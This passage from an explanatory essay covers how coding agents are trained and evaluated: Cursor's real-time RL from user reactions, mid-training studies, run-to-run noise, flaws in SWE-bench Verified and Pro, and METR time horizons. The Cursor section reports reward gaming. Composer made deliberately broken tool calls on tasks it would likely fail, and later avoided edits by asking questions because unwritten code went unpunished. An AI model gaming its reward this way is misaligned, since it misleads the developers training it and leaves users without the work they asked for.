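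Even in a matching scaffold, a model may call a tool that doesn't exist. The error has little effect on the final reward if hundreds of other calls succeed. For the next version of its model, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before such a mistake and recorded the resulting token probabilities (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). It then trained the model to match those probabilities at that turn without the reminder. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with a hint.

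Training on a close copy of the deployed tools and prompts suits a company that controls both the model and the scaffold and expects people to use them together. Developers of an open model can't know where people will run it, so it makes sense for them to train across scaffolds. Most products need some variety in training too, because users can add their own tools and instructions, and the scaffold changes with each update.

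### What real users add

A copied session can reproduce the files, the tools and the user's first request, but not how the user would have reacted to a different agent. If the recorded user wrote "you changed the wrong file", that message makes no sense after a rollout in which the student changed the right one. A model could play the user, but it would only be predicting the user's reactions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its model on live use instead. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs its evaluations and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so the data come from the current model or one very close to it.

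Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions among its users. Agent edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but most benchmarks don't measure the first two.

Users' reactions are also an imperfect reward. Suppose the agent makes the `+ 1` edit and the user sees that the missing third page has appeared. The user may keep the edit. Training would then reward it, even though it fails `test_full_pages`. Live feedback is more useful for things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the agent understood a vague request or changed more than the user wanted.

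The model can also exploit gaps in how a company turns reactions into rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

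Live learning is only an option for companies that have many users and can observe what happens to the agent's edits. It will also become slower as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but they expect that users of future agents may respond only every few hours or less often. Those users would be judging finished work, so each response should be more informative.

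## Testing whether the mismatch has been reduced

Cursor can compare two versions of its model among its own users, but most developers have to rely on benchmarks. A benchmark score can rise for reasons unrelated to the mismatch, such as extra training, a familiar scaffold, a memorised fix or luck.

### A procedure for judging a remedy

Suppose a developer has built a new set of mid-training data and wants to know whether it makes a better repository agent. A fair test would go as follows:

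1. Make three copies of one base model. Train the first on the new data and the second on the same number of tokens of ordinary code. Leave the third as it is.
2. Give all three identical later training, with the same examples and settings.
3. Test each copy several times on the same tasks. If the budget allows, repeat the training too.
4. Test in the scaffold used for training and in at least one that none of the copies has seen.
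5. Use repositories that appear nowhere in the training data.
6. Read a sample of trajectories to see whether the behaviour that the data should change has changed.

Studies leave out the second copy most often. Singhal and colleagues, for example, never used the same number of tokens for longer pretraining, so their results show that the mixture helps, but not that it is the best use of the computing time.

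The last step is to check whether a higher score reflects a smaller mismatch. If the data is meant to teach an agent to use test results, the developer can count how often the agent revises its fix after a test like `test_full_pages` fails. If the resolve rate rises but this count doesn't, the agent has probably become better at something else.

A gain after SFT may also disappear in RL. Singhal and colleagues ran 20 steps of RL on two models that had gone through the same SFT, only one of which had mid-training. The model with mid-training scored higher on SWE-bench Verified both before RL (63.2% vs. 61.2%) and after it (63.0% vs. 60.4%), but 20 steps are too few to show whether mid-training lets a model learn more from RL.

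### Why NVIDIA tested after a short SFT run

This procedure is expensive, so developers would like to judge the base model directly. They can't simply run it on SWE-bench, because a base model rarely writes the tool calls that a scaffold needs. Singhal and colleagues tried substitutes, including LoCoDiff, the test in which a model rebuilds a file from its commit history, and RepoBench, in which it predicts the next line of code using other files in the repository.

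| Mid-training tokens | LoCoDiff, exact matches | RepoBench score | SWE-bench Verified after SFT | SWE-bench Multilingual after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 70.1 | 60.7% | 55.8% |
| 100 billion | 21.5% | 71.2 | 64.1% | 57.4% |
| 500 billion | 26.8% | 72.4 | 64.5% | 62.8% |

All the scores in the table improve, but at different times. Most of the LoCoDiff gain came in the first 100 billion tokens, while most of the SWE-bench Multilingual gain came later. LoCoDiff scores are also easy to raise with data that resembles the benchmark. A mixture with 50% diff data scored higher after 10 billion tokens than the full mixture did after 500 billion. A developer who chose data by this score would use far too many diffs.

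Singhal and colleagues therefore gave every version the same SFT, either a short run of 33 billion tokens or a full one of 100 billion, and then tested it as an agent. The table shows the change, in percentage points, relative to a model without mid-training.

| Mid-training data and benchmark | After short SFT | After full SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Natural data only, Verified | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Natural data only, Multilingual | −0.2 | +1.2 |
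| With trajectories, Verified | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| With trajectories, Multilingual | +8.2 | +3.7 |

The short run identified the better mixture on both benchmarks but predicted the size of the gain poorly. It works as a first filter, and Singhal and colleagues base their main claims on the full runs.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, are more optimistic about testing base models. They replay a successful trajectory from a strong agent and run the task's tests after every edit. The first edit that makes the tests pass is the decisive step. In the shop example, this is step 6, where the agent replaces the `+ 1` version. The base model receives steps 1 to 5 as context, and the researchers measure how much probability it gives to the edit that followed:

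```
bits per byte = − Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it) / length of the edit in bytes
```

A lower number means the model assigned the edit a higher probability. Across ten base models, the ranking by this measure agreed closely with the ranking of their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation was 0.964, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. For HumanEval, an older test of writing single functions, the correlation was −0.394.

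The two NVIDIA studies have several researchers in common, and their findings are compatible. Singhal and colleagues also tried the decisive-step measure. It correlated better than their other substitutes, but not closely enough to guide their choice of data. Ranking ten models from different developers is easier than separating two versions of one model that differ by a point or two.

### How much of a difference is noise

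*daVinci-Dev*'s 72B model scored 58.2% with its pull-request data and 58.5% when the mid-training also included rollouts. If an agent has a resolve rate `p` on `n` tasks, the standard error is

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.58 × 0.42 / 500 ) ≈ 2.2 points
```

The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the agent would get on a very large number of similar tasks. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √2 times as large, about 3.1 points. A rise of 0.3 points, or one and a half tasks out of 500, is therefore too small to be evidence of improvement by itself.

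This calculation treats each score as one run on a separate random set of tasks. *daVinci-Dev* averaged four runs and used the same tasks for both models, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than calculated. The size of the difference depends on how much results vary between runs of the same model on the same tasks.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the variation between runs by testing 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely token, did not remove the variation.

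In one of their examples, two runs of the same model on a task about Django's `Paginator` class were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later put the new method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of four runs has a standard error of 0.75, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 1.1. The 0.3-point rise is still well within the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures match the formula

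```
runs = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²
```

where `σ` is the standard deviation between runs and `δ` is the improvement.

| Real improvement | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |
| 0.3 points | About 390 |

The last row applies the same formula to the difference in *daVinci-Dev*.

Repeated runs give a more accurate average for these 500 tasks, but they don't add new tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks, each run three times. When each task is correctly counted as one observation, the apparent improvement isn't significant (the test statistic was 2.41, and 2.78 was needed). Counting every run as a separate observation would have overstated the evidence. Repeated runs also don't show how much a model would change if its developers trained it again with a different random seed. Singhal and colleagues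 trained each version once, so their comparisons don't account for this variation.

#### Comparing task by task

Because both agents attempt the same tasks, a developer can ignore those on which they agree. Let `b` be the number of tasks that only the new agent solved and `c` the number that only the old one solved. McNemar's test asks whether the split between `b` and `c` is more uneven than coin tosses would make it:

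```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)
```

A value of `z` beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied an exact version of the test to the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Agents ranked next to each other in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 tasks. For a difference between two such agents to be unlikely to be chance, those tasks have to split at least 39 to 22, a difference of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points. If the agents had worked on separate sets of tasks, the difference would have to be about 5.4 percentage points.

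Pairing therefore helps a good deal, but not when the differences are very small. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty passed the test, and the typical gap between neighbours was a single task.

### What is wrong with SWE-bench Verified

More runs don't help if the tasks are faulty. OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

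The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail missing from the issue. In one task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails. Other tests check for features the issue doesn't describe. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the developers fixed all three in one pull request.

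The second problem is that models have memorized parts of the benchmark, whose issues and fixes have been public for years. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, and all three recalled details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix almost exactly from a short piece of the issue. On another task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from Django's release notes.

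These two problems interact. Removing the 82 flawed tasks leaves 418, or 83.6% of the benchmark. The 18 recent models that Goel and colleagues tested in late 2026 scored between 64.0% and 89.4%. If the best of them attempted all 500 tasks, it must have passed at least 29 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code or memorized it from its training data.

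Liu and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing results on older and newer pull requests, and the top ten entries did no better on the older ones. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because even the newest tasks in the benchmark are old enough for recent models to have trained on them.

When a comparison uses copies of one base model, every copy starts with any benchmark solutions that model memorised. This leaves less room for improvement but doesn't favour any copy. New training data can bias the comparison if it contains fixes for the benchmark's tasks, which is a particular risk with pull requests. *daVinci-Dev* and Singhal and colleagues both removed the benchmark's repositories from such data.

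The third problem is that all the tasks come from 12 Python repositories, so an agent could learn the habits of those projects without getting better at working on others. The tasks are also mostly bug fixes. Shi and colleagues classified 14,603 coding requests from real users and found a much wider mix of work.

By late 2026, SWE-bench Verified had become a poor way to rank the best agents. On the July leaderboard, the top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and none solved another 51, so only the remaining 164 distinguished them. The benchmark is still useful for weaker models. Liu and colleagues estimate that it provides 2.3 times as much information about a median entry, which solves 40% to 60% of the tasks, as about one in the top ten. The student models in most training studies are closer to the median.

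### SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that take longer and cover more kinds of change. Leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

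Many of the faults were the familiar ones, but some helped the agent. In 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers complained most often that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For example, the `+ 1` edit would pass if the shop's tests covered only 11 products. Scores on SWE-bench Pro can therefore be too high as well as too low.

The public containers also included later commits. Gupta and colleagues found that this leak raised some models' scores by up to 6.9%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying fixes from the commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

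DeepSWE avoids the main source of these problems because its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch. It has 113 tasks in Go, TypeScript, Python, Rust and JavaScript. Most require a new feature. A solution contains about six times as many separate blocks of changes as a SWE-bench Verified solution.

The DeepSWE benchmark shares its name with an older coding model, DeepSWE-preview, a 2025 version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to work as an agent. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this model among others. It solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which is a separate benchmark from DeepSWE, in the scaffold it had trained in.

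On the benchmark, Singhal and colleagues report the clearest gain for their larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super.

| Mid-training tokens | DeepSWE, short SFT | DeepSWE, full SFT | SWE-bench Pro, short SFT | SWE-bench Pro, full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 11.7% | 52.1% | 53.9% |
| 65 billion | 10.4% | 13.5% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| 280 billion | 12.4% | 15.7% | 52.2% | 51.8% |

A rise from 11.7% to 15.7% is a gain of between four and five tasks out of 113. Singhal and colleagues estimate that DeepSWE scores vary by about 2 points between runs, so a single difference of this size would be suggestive at best. It is more convincing because the score rose with each increase in mid-training, after both short and full SFT.

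By the same reasoning, the SWE-bench Pro results count against the recipe. After full SFT, the score fell steadily, by 2.1 points, which is about twice the usual variation between runs on that benchmark. Singhal and colleagues don't treat the fall as a consistent effect because it didn't appear after short SFT. Mid-training probably helped the larger model with long new tasks, but there is no sign that it helped with every kind of repository work.

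### Coding agents in late 2026

Many student models in the training studies have about 30 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading commercial models are far ahead of them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164 on Epoch AI's index of software-engineering benchmarks, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Both have since had successors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set new records on several outside benchmarks, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

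Private code is harder for coding agents than public code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on codebases licensed from companies, in which the top model, Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so the standard error could be as large as 15 points, even with eight attempts at each task.

The evaluation organisation METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities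 were still improving exponentially.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

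#### What the horizons imply about the mismatch

Long horizons are relevant to compounding errors. Suppose an agent has a constant chance per hour of making a mistake from which it never recovers. If its horizon is `h` hours, its chance of completing a task of `t` hours is

```
P(success) = 2^(−t/h)
```

With a one-hour horizon, the agent would complete a five-hour task about 3% of the time. After four doublings, with a 16-hour horizon, it would do so 81% of the time. In this simple model, each doubling of the horizon halves the hourly rate of mistakes that end in failure. Horizons couldn't keep doubling if the best agents often went off course as Lauffer and colleagues' 32B student did in the yamllint run.

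Frontier scores are evidence that developers can largely overcome the mismatch on checkable coding tasks, but they don't show which remedy was responsible. An agent can reach a longer time horizon by making fewer mistakes or by recovering from more of them. The companies also don't publish their training data. They may have used far more trajectories, more RL in containers, larger models or all of these, and outsiders can't compare models trained with and without the new data.

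The progress is also weaker where no test can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because the figures come from different tasks and methods. But a gap this large suggests that real work differs from benchmark tasks in important ways, much as benchmark tasks differ from static data.

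### What pass rates miss

A resolve rate of 50% can describe an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks or one that solves every task half the time. Running each task several times distinguishes the two. In its own scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. For a user who runs the agent once, the 15.5% figure better indicates whether they can rely on it.

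A project may still reject a fix that passes the tests. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. In their own tests, they removed single blocks of the agents' code on SWE-bench Verified and found that about 11% of the blocks were unnecessary. Of the unnecessary blocks they could check, 89% changed what the program did.

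Developers' own fixes contained about as much unnecessary code as agents' fixes did, and a stricter version of the measure reversed which group had less, so agents aren't clearly worse than people at avoiding it. But on DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unnecessary code (a correlation of −0.59 between resolve rate and the share of code that was needed). Choosing a model by pass rate alone could therefore mean choosing one whose changes take longer to review.

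Pass rates also don't show how an agent reached its fix. Gupta and colleagues ran 38 models in one scaffold, five times each, and found that models with nearly equal scores differed in how often they edited, tested and undid useful work. This matters when judging a remedy, because two training methods could produce the same score even if only one teaches an agent to recover from mistakes.

To test recovery, a developer could adapt the decisive-step method of Yu and colleagues to start from a weaker agent's mistakes instead of a strong agent's successful trajectory. The developer would restore the repository to its state just after the weaker agent broke something and let both versions of the model continue from there. In the shop example, each version would start after the `+ 1` edit and the failure of `test_full_pages`. The share of these runs that end in a correct fix would measure recovery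 separately from the ability to avoid the mistake.
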